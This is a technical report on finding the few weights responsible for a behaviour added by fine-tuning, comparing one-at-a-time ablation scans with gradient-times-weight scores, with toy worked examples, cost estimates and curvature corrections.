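# Finding the few weights behind a fine-tuned behaviour: removing each one in turn compared with gradient-based selection

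## What it means to find the weights behind a fine-tuned behaviour

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a string of letters, into an output through many multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by are called weights, or parameters, and training adjusts them. Weights are arranged in tables called matrices. Each row of a matrix combines the incoming numbers into one outgoing number and is called a neuron, though some studies define neurons differently. A small research model has a few million weights, and a large language model has billions.

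Training needs a loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers on a set of examples. If the right answer is 5 and the network outputs 7, one simple loss is the squared difference, 4. Language models mostly use a loss based on the probability they gave to the correct next word. The gradient of the loss has one entry per weight, which is the rate at which the loss would change if that weight alone increased slightly. A training step computes the gradient and then shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate sets the size of the shift.

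Most language models are trained in at least two stages. Pretraining uses a very large, general dataset. Fine-tuning then continues training on a smaller set of examples chosen for some purpose, often with a learning rate ten to a thousand times lower, according to *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks* (Jain, Kirk and colleagues, 2023). In this report, the earlier task is the one the model could do before fine-tuning, and the fine-tuned task is the one it was fine-tuned on.

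### Poor performance is not proof of a lost capability

Fine-tuning often ruins a model's performance on an earlier task. In *Spectral Unforgetting* (2026), 13 of 14 fine-tuning runs ended with a collapse on at least one benchmark. One model became better at medical questions but drastically worse at mathematics. The natural interpretation is that the new training overwrote whatever the model used for the old task.

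Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, tested that reading with invented people. They pretrained a model on biographies of 100,000 invented people, trained it to answer questions about them, and then trained it on 20,000 new people. Accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to around 10% within the first 150 training steps. They then took one copy of the model from those first 150 steps and another from the end of training, trained each for one pass on half of the old questions, and tested it on the other half. The early copy scored nearly 100% and the late copy 96%. Since the half used for training did not contain the answers to the test half, those answers must still have been in the weights.

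Even a refresher of that kind is sometimes unnecessary. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained a model only on new facts. Its recall of one group of old facts collapsed and then partly returned, although the old facts never reappeared in training. The recall that returned must have come from knowledge that survived the collapse.

Other recoveries are weaker evidence that skills survive fine-tuning. *HyperRepair* (2026) describes attaching a small extra network to a fine-tuned model, which restores its general skills to 93.4% of the original models' average score. But the added network may supply some of the skill itself, so we can't tell from this figure how much survived in the fine-tuned model.

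Fine-tuning can also cause real forgetting. In the experiment by Palit and colleagues, the old facts eroded slowly and permanently after the partial recovery. Jain and colleagues could not revive one of their models at all after fine-tuning it with a large learning rate. A model that scores badly on the earlier task may therefore have lost the ability or still retain it, and we can only find out which by intervening on the model. If the intervention restores performance on the earlier task, the result is a revival.

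Fine-tuning can hide a capability without removing it, and the change that hides it need not be confined to a few weights. Palit and colleagues traced the collapse in recall of old facts to a shift that moved the model's internal representations of all those facts in a common direction. They restored old facts in a pretrained language model by subtracting a single direction from each weight update. Such a direction can involve every entry of a weight matrix. If it does, removing a handful of weights is the wrong way to recover the capability, even when little has been lost. Localisation is the further claim that a few identifiable weights are responsible for a behaviour, and it needs separate evidence.

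### The wrapper

Localisation is most plausible when fine-tuning has added something small to a capability that it left unchanged. For example, a model that has learned to count the a's in a string might be fine-tuned to count b's, using strings that all happen to contain exactly one more b than a. The model could learn a new procedure for counting b's, or it could keep counting a's and add one, which also gives the right answer on every training example. The shortcut fails only on strings that break the pattern. Given five a's and nine b's, a model using it would answer six instead of nine.

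Jain and colleagues call the added step a wrapper. The pretrained model computes *f*(*x*) (count the a's), and the fine-tuned model computes *g*(*f*(*x*)), where *g* (add one) is the wrapper. By their definition, a model has a capability, over a stated range of inputs, if a simple linear readout of its internal numbers at some layer gives the right answer. The final output may differ from that answer, so a model can have a capability that its behaviour no longer shows.

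The wrapper is one of three hypotheses about fine-tuning that Jain and colleagues consider. The others are that fine-tuning deletes the old capability and that it amplifies the use of a different one. They found wrappers mostly where the old capability was only "weakly relevant", meaning it solved the fine-tuning examples through an accidental pattern, as in the counting case, but would fail on the task in general. In several of their counting models, removing a few weights or neurons restored the earlier count.

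A toy network with two weights, *u* and *v*, illustrates this. Its output is *u* × (number of a's) + *v*. Pretraining sets *u* to 1 and *v* to 0, so the network counts the a's. Fine-tuning on the strings described above changes *v* to 1 and leaves *u* unchanged. The table gives the average squared error on three strings with four, five and six a's (and hence five, six and seven b's), for the intact fine-tuned network and after removals. Removing, or ablating, a weight here means setting it to zero without retraining.

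| Weight removed | Loss on counting a (earlier task) | Loss on counting b (fine-tuned task) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 |
| *v* | 0 | 1 |
| *u* | 16.7 | 25.7 |
| Both | 25.7 | 36.7 |

Removing *v* revives the earlier task completely and spoils the fine-tuned one. Removing *u* wrecks both, because both depend on the count of a.

### The search problem

In a real network, nobody knows in advance which weight corresponds to *v*. Let *L*(*S*) be the loss on the earlier task after removing every weight in a set *S*, and *L*(∅) the loss of the untouched fine-tuned model. The problem is to find the smallest set *S* for which *L*(*S*) ≤ *τ*, where *τ* is a target well below *L*(∅). Without this target, any single weight whose removal slightly lowered the loss would count as a solution. Equivalently, we can fix the number of removals at *K* and look for the *K* weights whose joint removal lowers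 the loss most.

There are too many sets of weights to try them all. A network with *N* weights has 2^*N* possible sets, as Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016) point out in *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference* for the related problem of shrinking a network. Even if we fix the size of the set, the number is large: a model with three million weights, about the size of one that Jain and colleagues used, has about 4.5 trillion pairs and far more triples.

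Cleverer algorithms face obstacles too. Sharma and Srivastava (2020), in *The PSPACE-hardness of understanding neural circuits*, proved that finding the smallest set of neurons behind a behaviour is PSPACE-hard, which means that nobody knows a fast general method for it. But their proof concerns biological circuits with feedback loops and relies on such circuits being hard even to simulate. A network without loops can be simulated quickly, so the theorem does not carry over directly. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) is closer to the present case because it deals with artificial networks. It links the search for the smallest circuit to the minimum hitting set problem, a classic hard problem (NP-complete) that asks for the fewest items that include at least one from each of several groups.

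The same work distinguishes two meanings of "minimal". A set of weights can be minimal because nothing can be dropped from it, or because no smaller set works. Suppose removing weights 1 and 2 together revives the earlier task, but removing either one alone does not. The pair is then minimal in the first sense, but not in the second if removing weight 3 alone also revives the task. A search that starts from a working set and trims it can stop at the pair and never find weight 3.

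In practice researchers give up on comparing sets and score the candidates individually, then remove the highest-scoring ones together. There are two main ways to get the scores:

- An exhaustive scan removes each candidate in turn, measures the loss on the earlier task, and puts the candidate back.
- The gradient-times-weight score multiplies each weight by its entry in the gradient of that loss, and so estimates the effect of every removal from one gradient computation.

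Both take it for granted that weights which score well singly will do well as a group.

### How the search differs from pruning for compression

Both methods come from pruning, the practice of deleting weights to make a network smaller or faster. In *Optimal Brain Damage*, an early and influential paper, Le Cun, Denker and Solla defined the "saliency" of a weight as the change in the loss caused by deleting it, which meant setting it to zero and freezing it there. They looked for the set of weights whose deletion would raise the loss least, but judged finding it exactly to be "practically insoluble" even for a network of about 2,600 weights.

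Compression involves finding weights that do not matter. Molchanov and colleagues define the goal as keeping the loss after pruning as close as possible to the loss before it, while limiting how many weights remain. Revival involves finding weights that do a lot of harm. If all the weights were ranked by how much removing each one changes the loss, from the largest fall to the largest rise, the candidates for compression would be near zero and the candidates for revival would be those with the largest falls. In the toy network, a third weight attached to an input that is always zero would be ideal for compression and useless for revival.

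For this reason, the sign of the change must be kept. Molchanov and colleagues compared signed and absolute versions of the measured change and found that the absolute version worked better for compression. Using it for revival would be a mistake, because it gives the same score to a weight whose removal repairs the earlier task and one whose removal damages it by the same amount.

The choice of loss also differs. Someone compressing a network measures the loss on the task the network now performs. Le Cun and colleagues could assume that training had minimised this loss, so that a small change to any weight would leave it level or raise it. A fine-tuned model is generally not at a minimum of the loss on its earlier task, because fine-tuning has moved it away from that minimum, so removing a weight can lower that loss.

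Choosing the wrong weights also matters more in a revival experiment than in pruning. Le Cun and colleagues deleted about 1,500 of their network's weights, some 60%, and after retraining the network performed almost as well as before. A few bad choices among 1,500 do little harm, and retraining can make up for them. In a revival experiment, researchers remove perhaps one weight or ten, do not retrain, and report those weights as the finding.

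### Necessary, sufficient or specific

A researcher who has found a set of weights may make any of three claims about it. The terms for these claims come from work on circuits, the small parts of a network that carry out a given task.

A set is *necessary* for the fine-tuned behaviour if the behaviour fails without it. A necessary set may still include weights that did not come from fine-tuning. In the toy network, both *u* and *v* are necessary for reporting the count of b, but only *v* came from fine-tuning. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) warns of the same problem in language models, where removal may have a large effect because it damages general-purpose parts that support many tasks. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, therefore count a set as necessary only if removing it hurts the behaviour more than removing a random set of the same size and make-up.

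A set is *sufficient* if it can produce the behaviour. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) gives the usual test for circuits, which is whether the model can still do the task when everything outside the set is ablated. *v* fails this test, because without *u* the network outputs 1 for every string. For a wrapper, the better test is whether copying the set's fine-tuned values into the pretrained model produces the new behaviour. *v* passes this test. The first test checks for the whole mechanism and the second only for what fine-tuning added, so a claim of sufficiency is hard to assess unless its author says which test it relies on.

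Necessity and sufficiency do not imply each other. If fine-tuning had built two copies of a wrapper, each able to produce the behaviour alone, each copy would be sufficient but not necessary. *Slaying the Hydra* makes the same point about circuits, since other components may compensate when a circuit is removed. The size of the set also matters, because the complete model is trivially both necessary and sufficient for everything it does, as *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) notes.

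A set is *specific* if removing it affects the behaviour in question much more than it affects others. Li and Subramani measured this on six tasks in five language models. For each task, they compared the accuracy lost by removing its own circuit with the average loss from removing the other five tasks' circuits. When the circuits consisted of attention heads and whole MLP blocks, the large units that make up most of such models, the difference was 0.7 percentage points under one of their two selection methods. Most of these circuits were necessary for their tasks, but removing another task's circuit did nearly as much damage. With individual neurons, defined in their study as single units inside the MLP blocks, the difference rose to 29.4 points. This is encouraging for a search at the level of neurons or weights, but the tasks were ordinary ones, such as addition and multiple-choice questions,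 and none was a behaviour added by fine-tuning.

Revival of the earlier task is better evidence of localisation than failure of the fine-tuned task alone, because removing a shared weight such as *u* tends to harm the earlier task too. But revival does not show that the removed weights serve only the fine-tuned task. If *v* also contributed to a third task, such as counting the letter c, removing it would still perfectly restore the model's ability to count the letter a, and only a test of the third task would reveal the harm.

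## Removing every weight in turn

An exhaustive scan of a fine-tuned model's weights works as follows:

1. Run the intact model on a fixed set of earlier-task examples and record its average loss, *L*(∅).
2. Set one weight, *i*, to zero and run the model on the same examples to get *L*({*i*}).
3. Put the weight's old value back.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for every other weight.
5. Rank the weights by their improvement, *d*ᵢ = *L*(∅) − *L*({*i*}), with the largest positive value first.

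In the toy network, *v* scores 1 − 0 = 1 and *u* scores 1 − 16.7 = −15.7, so *v* comes first. A scan of *N* weights takes *N* + 1 runs of the model. It needs no gradients, so it works with any measure of performance.

Runs must be identical except for the removed weight. When Molchanov and colleagues scanned an image network, they cropped every picture the same way each time and turned off dropout, a training technique that randomly disables neurons. Otherwise, some of the differences they measured would have been due to chance.

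### From skeletonization to the "oracle"

The idea goes back at least to 1988, when Mozer and Smolensky defined the relevance of a unit (a neuron or an input) in *Skeletonization* as the network's error without it minus the error with it. This is *d*ᵢ with the sign reversed. To discard units the network didn't need, they cut the least relevant one, retrained the network and repeated. But measuring relevance this way took a full pass through the training data for every unit, so they switched to an estimate based on a derivative.

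Mozer and Smolensky removed whole units, but they noted that the same procedure could work on single connections. Segee and Carter (1991), in *Fault Tolerance of Pruned Multilayer Networks*, zeroed every weight in turn in networks of 150 to 250 weights that had learned to compute a sine wave. In one network of 180 weights, removing any one of several weights raised the typical error by at least 0.707, which is the error of a network that outputs zero for every input. Removing a single weight can therefore ruin a learned function, at least in a very small network.

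Molchanov and colleagues named the measured change in loss the "oracle" criterion and judged scores that take less compute by how closely they agreed with it. The name is too strong, because a better oracle would consider every combination of removals, as Ding, Ding and colleagues (2019) point out in *Approximated Oracle Filter Pruning for Destructive CNN Width Optimization*.

Molchanov and colleagues fine-tuned a network to recognise 200 species of birds, then removed each of its 4,224 feature maps, one at a time. Feature maps are the outputs of small groups of weights called filters. Many removals changed the loss very little, a few raised it a lot, and some lowered it slightly. The loss could fall only slightly because it started at 0.00461 and could not go below zero. If a network now does badly on an earlier task, its loss on that task has room to fall much further.

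### Loss or accuracy

Accuracy is a poor measure for ranking single weights, even though a revival ultimately means getting answers right. On 1,000 examples, accuracy changes in steps of 0.1 percentage points. A removal that makes every right answer slightly more likely but changes none of the model's choices would score zero, so most weights would tie.

Measuring the loss can reveal much smaller effects. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, zeroed a sample of single weights in four small language models and measured the change in the usual next-word loss. The changes ranged from more than 0.001 to less than 0.000001, where numerical noise obscured them. One of these models had a total loss of 2.34, so even the larger changes were tiny.

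The loss can also fall without any gain in right answers. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.001 and a wrong answer 0.9. If removing a weight raises the right answer's probability to 0.1, the loss on that example drops from 6.9 to 2.3, but the model still answers wrongly. A sensible approach is therefore to rank weights by loss and then check the model's accuracy with the top-ranked weights removed.

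The choice of loss can also change which neuron seems more relevant. Mozer and Smolensky trained a network in which one neuron handled a rule covering 15 of 16 cases and another handled the single exception. With absolute error, they estimated the relevance of the rule neuron at 1.49 and the exception neuron at 0.17. With squared error, the exception neuron scored slightly higher, at 0.033 against 0.029. Squared error is nearly flat close to the right answer, so its derivative there is a poor guide to the effect of a removal. Removing each weight in turn is less affected by this problem because it measures the error after the removal.

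### What the score measures

The score *d*ᵢ is the average effect, over one set of examples, of setting weight *i* to zero and leaving the others unchanged.

The choice of examples matters because a weight may be active on only a few inputs. In a model trained on Python code, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim found a weight that mattered almost only at the words "import" and "from". Removing it changed the average loss by 0.00042. On examples without those words, the weight would have seemed to have no effect. Similarly, a relevant weight can go undetected if the test set for the earlier task leaves out some kinds of input.

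A high score does not show that fine-tuning created the weight's effect, because the scan does not include a comparison with the pretrained model. A weight that fine-tuning left unchanged can score well if zeroing it happens to offset the wrapper. A weight that matters may also score zero if another weight has the same effect. When a scan covers millions of weights, some will score well on a given set of examples by chance.

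The score is also a poor predictor of how the model would perform after more training. Feng, Tao and Wang (2024), in *Is Oracle Pruning the True Oracle?*, trained 37,000 models to compare the loss right after pruning with performance after retraining. The rank correlation between that loss and final accuracy was 0.02, 0.01 and 0.19 in three standard image networks. It would be clearly negative if lower loss predicted higher accuracy. This is a serious problem for compression, which usually includes retraining, but not for revival experiments, which leave it out. Feng and colleagues accept that the oracle approach can still work when no retraining follows.

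### The cost of a scan

The total time is the number of candidates multiplied by the time for one evaluation, which is one run through all the test examples. The small transformer that Jain and colleagues trained has about 3 million weights, six blocks and an internal width of 192. (A transformer is the type of network behind most language models.) In the standard layout, each block has 1,728 matrix rows, or about 10,400 across all six. The table assumes 0.1 seconds per evaluation for this model and one second for a model with 7 billion weights. The last column is for ten rounds of removal, with a new scan before each.

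| Model and unit removed | Candidates | One scan | Ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer, rows | 10,400 | 17 minutes | 2.9 hours |
| Small transformer, weights | 3 million | 3.5 days | 35 days |
| Large model, weights | 7 billion | 222 years | 2,200 years |

A scan is easy to divide among machines because no test in a round depends on another. A thousand machines could test the 7 billion weights in about 81 days. A single machine could run a full scan of the small transformer, and the main reason to avoid it is inconvenience. Jain and colleagues chose weights and neurons by gradient in a single step instead of running a full scan.

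### Weights, rows or larger units

Scanning rows takes about 290 times less compute than scanning weights in the small transformer. It also measures the combined effect of removing every weight in a row, typically 192 or 768 of them, rather than the effect of removing each weight alone.

In the toy network, *u* and *v* both feed the single output neuron, so removing that neuron removes both and raises the loss on the earlier task from 1 to 25.7. A scan of neurons would therefore reject the only one that contains the wrapper. Removing larger units works when fine-tuning has put the wrapper in a neuron of its own, or in an existing one that contributes little to the earlier task.

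Segee and Carter's results suggest that mixed neurons are common. Even in the neurons that mattered most to their networks, removing some of the weights had almost no effect. We can therefore infer little about a particular weight from the score of its whole neuron.

One compromise is to scan all the rows first and then the single weights in the best rows. For 20 rows of 192 weights, the second stage adds 3,840 evaluations, or about six minutes. This two-stage scan will still miss a wrapper weight in a row that the earlier task needs.

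### Rescoring after each removal

A scan scores each weight with all the others in place, so the remaining scores may be wrong once one weight is removed. Suppose a network counts the a's correctly and then adds three learned numbers, 1, 1 and −1. Its answer is always one too high, so its squared error is 1. Removing either of the positive numbers brings the error to 0, so they tie for the best score. Removing both makes every answer one too low, and the error is 1 again.

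Greedy repetition avoids this by removing only the top candidate, rescanning the rest, and repeating until the loss reaches the target or no removal lowers it. In the example, it would remove one of the positive numbers and stop.

Molchanov and colleagues found that signed scores performed poorly in a test without rescoring. They ranked the feature maps of their bird network once and removed them one by one in that order. The removals that helped individually had large effects, which together caused instability. Revival experiments also select weights with large effects, so removing many of those weights at once carries the same risk.

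Ding and colleagues tested rescoring on the first layer of AlexNet, an image network, without retraining. They removed its 64 filters one by one, either rescoring after every removal or using the initial scores throughout. Accuracy fell much less with rescoring, and they concluded that rescoring was essential.

They give the compute needed for greedy repetition as proportional to *c* × *q* × *γ*, for *c* candidates, *q* removals and *γ* examples. The number of evaluations is lower than *c* × *q* because each round has one fewer candidate than the last. Removing all 64 filters takes 64 + 63 + … + 1 = 2,080 evaluations, or 20.8 million passes through the network if each evaluation uses 10,000 examples.

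Greedy removal takes far less computation than trying all combinations. Feng and colleagues could try them all only in a miniature network with ten filters per layer, where there are 252 ways to remove five from one layer. But the greedy method can miss a pair of weights if removing both helps and removing either one alone does not.

### Making the scan cheaper

Halving the number of examples roughly halves the computation. In the AlexNet test, going from 10,000 examples to 100,000 improved the results only marginally. But a filter contains many weights and tends to have a larger effect than any one of them, so a scan of single weights may need more examples to tell the weights apart. A researcher can score every weight on a small set of examples and rescore only the best few thousand on a larger one.

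Engineers who study hardware faults also change one weight at a time, to see how much damage a fault would do, and they often test only a sample of the weights. *TreeFI* (2026) uses patterns in the weights' values to cut the number of tests by a factor of 6.4 to 17.9 compared with standard statistical sampling. Sampling is suitable for estimating how vulnerable each layer is, but not for finding one particular weight, which a random 10% sample has a 90% chance of missing. Gradient scores offer a more targeted way to draw up a shortlist.

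**Reusing computation.** *SpikeFI* (2024), another fault-testing tool, saves time without skipping any candidates. It runs the intact network once and stores the output of every layer. To test a change in layer 5, it starts from the stored output of layer 4. In a six-block model with equal work in each block, each test then computes an average of 3.5 blocks, which cuts the 3.5-day scan to about two days. The tool also keeps each batch of examples in the graphics processor's memory while it tests all the changes, so it doesn't have to reload the batch for each test.

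SpikeFI also stops a test early if the changed layer's output is the same as before. This works well in the networks it was built for, whose neurons either fire or do not, so a small change often doesn't affect the output. In an ordinary network, most removals alter the layer's output at least slightly. Stopping whenever the difference is small is riskier, because that difference can still change the final answer.

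Removing many weights at once, then splitting the groups that look promising, could reduce the number of tests the most. If removing a group reliably showed whether it contained the wrapper, 22 rounds of halving would find one weight among 3 million.

Approximated Oracle Filter Pruning (Ding et al.) uses a version of this to find filters that can be removed from a network with little damage. For each batch of examples, it switches off a random half of the candidate filters in a layer and records the resulting damage for every filter in that half. After many batches, it averages each filter's records, keeps the half of the candidates with the lowest averages, and repeats the process on those. Once every remaining filter's average is below a set threshold, it prunes them all. If the effects of filters add up, the averages rank the filters correctly, because the other filters switched off with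 each one are chosen at random and add about the same amount to every average.

On AlexNet, this came close to the full greedy scan. But Ding and colleagues gave both methods the same total number of examples in that test, so the result shows that random halves can rank filters well but doesn't establish that they save computation. In normal use, the method saves time by scoring filters while the network retrains and by measuring damage at the next layer instead of the final output. Neither shortcut helps much with revival, because there is no retraining to share and a change in the next layer's output doesn't show whether the earlier task got better or worse.

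Removing large groups also works poorly for revival, because a group that does damage when removed may still contain the wrapper. In the toy network, removing *u* and *v* together gives a loss of 25.7, and a search that discarded the pair would never test *v* alone. Switching off half of a real layer is likely to ruin performance on the earlier task in the same way. Large groups suit compression better, because a group that does no damage when removed contains mostly filters that the network can spare.

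Small groups are safer. Dividing 3 million weights into random groups of 100 gives 30,000 tests, which take 50 minutes at 0.1 seconds each. Testing every weight in the ten best groups adds less than two minutes. Whether this finds a lone wrapper weight depends on whether the earlier task needs any of the other 99 weights in its group. The chance that it needs none of them is about 91% if it needs one weight in a thousand overall, and 37% if it needs one in a hundred. In the second case, the search takes several rounds with new random groups.

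## Estimating every removal from one gradient

The gradient-times-weight score uses the slope of the loss at each weight's current value to roughly estimate the loss after that weight is removed, so it doesn't require a separate run for every candidate.

### Deriving the score

Take one weight with value *w*. Let *g* be its entry in the gradient and *h* its curvature, which is the rate at which *g* changes as the weight increases. A Taylor expansion estimates a function near a point from its slope and curvature at that point. If the weight changes by *δ* and all the others stay the same, the loss changes by about *gδ* + *hδ*²/2. Removal takes the weight from *w* to zero, so *δ* = −*w* and the change in the loss is about

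−*gw* + *hw*²/2.

The score *gw* leaves out the second term and reverses the sign of the first, so it estimates *d*ᵢ, the improvement that a scan would measure. Removing a weight with a large positive score should lower the loss, and removing one with a large negative score should raise it.

The score also indicates how further training would change a weight. Lubana and Dick (2020), in *A Gradient Flow Framework for Analyzing Network Pruning*, show that if a model trains in very small steps, the square of each weight changes at a rate of −2*gw*. A positive score on the earlier task therefore means that more training on that task would begin by shrinking the weight. The weight should not necessarily go all the way to zero, though, and most of the method's errors come from assuming that it should.

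### From scores to removals

Jain and colleagues used the score as follows:

1. Run the fine-tuned model on examples of the earlier task and compute the loss against that task's right answers.
2. Backpropagate. Backpropagation is the standard algorithm for computing gradients. It works backwards from the loss through the layers and gives the entry for every weight in one pass.
3. Multiply each weight by its gradient entry.
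4. Pick the *K* weights with the largest products, keeping the sign, so that −5 ranks below 1.
5. Set all *K* to zero together and test the model again.

A backward pass takes roughly twice as long as an ordinary run, so computing a gradient takes about as long as three runs. At the speeds assumed for the scan, scoring every weight takes 0.3 seconds instead of days for the small transformer, and three seconds instead of centuries for the model with 7 billion weights. The method is practical at that size. *LLM-Pruner* (Ma, Fang and Wang, 2023) scored the weights of the language model LLaMA-7B, which has 6.7 billion, using ten short passages from books. *Beyond Size* (Das and Ranjan, 2023) also needed only a few samples to prune several families of language models.

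The main drawback of backpropagation is the extra memory it needs to store one gradient entry per weight and the intermediate results of the forward run. *MINI-LLM* (2024) describes a way to avoid this by shifting all the weights slightly in a random direction, measuring how the loss changes, and estimating the gradient from many such shifts. This works badly for finding single weights, because the effects of all the other weights add noise to each weight's estimate. If 3 million weights have gradients of similar size, the noise from one random direction is about 1,700 times as large as a typical weight's gradient. Averaging over about 3 million directions would reduce the noise to the size of the gradient, but a full scan would be quicker.

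Computing gradients is fast enough that rescoring after every removal is also practical. Ten rounds take ten gradient computations, or three seconds for the small transformer.

### Why the gradient must come from the earlier task

Fine-tuning usually ends near a minimum of the loss on the fine-tuned task, where the gradient is close to zero. The toy network gets every fine-tuning example right, so both *u* and *v* score exactly zero on that task. On the earlier task, its answers are all too high by one, and both weights have clearly nonzero gradients.

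Le Cun and colleagues could drop the gradient term because they pruned fully trained networks, whose gradient on the training data is close to zero. Ma and colleagues kept the term because text from outside a language model's training data gives a gradient that is not zero.

Looking for the weights that the fine-tuned task needs most is no substitute. In the toy network, this search would choose *u*, the weight that does the original counting. *GradPruner* (2026) scores parameters with gradients from the first 1% of fine-tuning, while the loss on the new task is still falling steeply. That is a reasonable way to find weights that matter for the new task, but it has a similar limitation here because both tasks may use those weights.

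The examples must also be typical of the earlier task in both format and content. *The Fragility and Dynamics of LLM Pruning-Recovery Steps* (2026) cites several studies in which the choice of examples substantially changed the performance of pruned language models. Jain and colleagues put a marker for the earlier task at the start of each string, so the model received the same instruction as in pretraining.

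### Scoring a whole neuron

To first order, the effect of removing several weights is the sum of their separate effects, so a neuron's score is the sum of *gw* over its row.

*Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning* (Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues, 2019) derives the same sum from a "gate", a multiplier on the neuron's output with the value 1. Setting the gate to zero removes the neuron. The gradient of the loss with respect to the gate equals the sum of *gw* over the neuron's incoming weights, counting any constant the neuron adds to its inputs as one of those weights. The estimate Mozer and Smolensky adopted in 1988 was a derivative of this kind.

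Some pruning methods group a neuron's incoming weights with its outgoing ones, which can count the same removal twice. Many networks use ReLU units, which pass on a positive input unchanged and output zero otherwise. In these units, the incoming and outgoing weights have the same total score because both totals equal the gradient of the same gate. Ma and colleagues tried four ways of combining the scores in a group: adding them, multiplying them, taking the largest, and using only the last part of the group. The last option avoids the double count because deleting the final part already removes everything the group computes.

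A neuron's score can be small because large scores in its row cancel. If a row has scores of 3, −3 and 1, the estimated improvement in the loss is 1 from removing the whole row, but 3 from removing only the first weight.

### Signed, absolute and squared scores

Pruning papers often use |*gw*| or (*gw*)² instead of *gw*, because pruning is meant to keep the loss unchanged. A revival search must keep the sign, as a scan does.

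For single weights, the absolute and squared scores give the same ranking. The rankings can differ for whole neurons, whose squared scores also depend on whether the squaring comes before or after the addition. In the row above, squaring the sum gives 1 and summing the squares gives 19. In 2019, Molchanov and colleagues generally summed the squares when they scored weights directly. They had found that the square of the sum poorly predicted a large group's measured importance, because the average gradients in a trained network tend to zero. This matters less in a revival experiment, where the gradients come from the earlier task.

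Scores can also cancel across examples. If removing a weight would improve results on half the examples by 3 and worsen them on the other half by 3, its average score is zero, the same as for a weight that does nothing. Zero is a fair estimate of the average effect, but it doesn't show that removal might restore performance on the earlier task for one kind of input and badly damage it for another.

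Taking the absolute value of each example's score before averaging does detect such a weight. In their 2016 paper, Molchanov and colleagues argue that this is why first-order scores work for compression even after training has driven the average signed score close to zero. If a weight's scores are normally distributed around zero, their average absolute value is about 0.8 times their standard deviation, so it measures how strongly the weight affects individual examples. This is useful for deciding which weights a network can spare, but it doesn't show whether removing them would help. In a revival experiment, if a weight has a large absolute score but a signed score near zero, it is worth scoring each type of example separately.

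### How a large score can pick the wrong weight

The toy network, with its weights *u* and *v* renamed *w*₁ and *w*₂, outputs *w*₁*x* + *w*₂. Both weights are 1. For a string with five a's, *x* is 5 and the right answer on the earlier task is 5, but the network outputs 6. The loss, half the squared error, is 0.5.

| | *w*₁ | *w*₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient *g* | 5 | 1 |
| Score *gw* | 5 | 1 |
| Curvature *h* | 25 | 1 |
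| Predicted change in loss, −*gw* + *hw*²/2 | +7.5 | −0.5 |
| Measured change in loss | +7.5 | −0.5 |

The score ranks *w*₁ first by a wide margin. But removing *w*₁ gives an output of 1 and raises the loss from 0.5 to 8, while removing *w*₂ gives exactly the right answer. With *K* = 1, the top-*K* procedure would remove *w*₁, destroying the network's ability to count and leaving the wrapper in place.

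The gradient is correct. Lowering *w*₁ slightly reduces the loss five times as fast as lowering *w*₂, because *w*₁ multiplies an input of 5. But the best value for *w*₁, with *w*₂ unchanged, is 0.8, and removal takes it far past that to zero. Removal also sets *w*₂ to zero, which is its best value.

More generally, when the curvature is positive, the loss as a function of one weight is approximately a parabola with its lowest point at *w* − *g*/*h*. Removing the weight lowers the loss only if zero is closer to that point than the current value is, that is, if *gw* is greater than *hw*²/2. Doubling a weight while *g* and *h* stay the same doubles *gw* but quadruples *hw*²/2. The score is therefore least reliable for large weights, and multiplying by *w* also moves these weights up the ranking. Large inputs have a similar effect, since in this example the gradient of *w*₁ is proportional to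 *x* but the curvature is proportional to *x*².

Rescoring after each removal does not fix this mistake. Removing *w*₁ leaves an output of 1 and an error of −4, so *w*₂ scores −4. No remaining weight has a positive score, so the search stops with a loss of 8.

In 2016, Molchanov and colleagues said they left out the curvature term partly because of the computation it requires and partly because they expected ReLU units to keep it small. In the two-weight example, though, the curvature comes from the squared error, so a ReLU on the output would not change it.

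### Adding the curvature

The curvature term corrects both scores in the example exactly, because the loss there is quadratic in each weight. In a real network the correction is only approximate, and the curvatures must first be computed or estimated.

The second derivatives form a matrix called the Hessian, with one row and one column per weight. Its diagonal entries are the curvatures *h*. The off-diagonal entries measure how changing one weight alters the gradient of another, and they matter when several weights are removed together. Removing both weights in the example raises the loss by 12, although the separate changes add up to 7. The other 5 comes from the off-diagonal entries.

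*Optimal Brain Damage* makes three assumptions: the off-diagonal entries do not matter, the network is at a minimum of the loss, and the loss is close to quadratic. This leaves only *hw*²/2, which the paper uses as each weight's saliency. The sum of the deleted weights' saliencies predicted the rise in loss well for about the first 800 deletions, or about 30% of the network, and then underestimated it.

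Computing the diagonal need not take much longer than computing the gradient, but it requires special code. Molchanov and colleagues' 2016 implementation took 30 times as long as their first-order score, though they note that a better one might take only 50% longer than that score.

For revival, the second assumption fails. At a minimum no curvature is negative, so *hw*²/2 never predicts an improvement from removing a weight. In the example the saliencies are 12.5 for *w*₁ and 0.5 for *w*₂. This ranks the wrapper, *w*₂, as the safer weight to delete, but in a larger network every idle weight would have a saliency near zero and rank as safer still. A revival search needs both terms, *gw* − *hw*²/2.

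Away from a minimum, some curvatures may be negative, and the formula then predicts a greater benefit from removing larger weights. These predictions need particular caution. In 2019, Molchanov and colleagues found that pruning an image network by the signed saliencies of Optimal Brain Damage made it unstable, because this removed neurons with negative saliencies first.

A common shortcut replaces *h* with the empirical Fisher, which is the average of the squared gradients from individual examples. Ma and colleagues used it because the full Hessian of a language model is far too large to compute. It made little difference to their results. After they removed 20% of LLaMA-7B without retraining, its average accuracy on seven tests was 56.7% with the first-order score and 56.8% with the Fisher term added. However, they removed the parts with the smallest scores, while revival takes the weights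 with the largest scores, where the curvature can change which weights are selected.

*WoodFisher* (Singh and Alistarh, 2020) compared the empirical Fisher with the true Hessian in small networks and found similar patterns but different scales. If the curvature term is the whole score, a wrong scale doesn't change the ranking. But when the formula subtracts that term from *gw*, a wrong scale can change the sign of the result, which depends on which of the two is larger.

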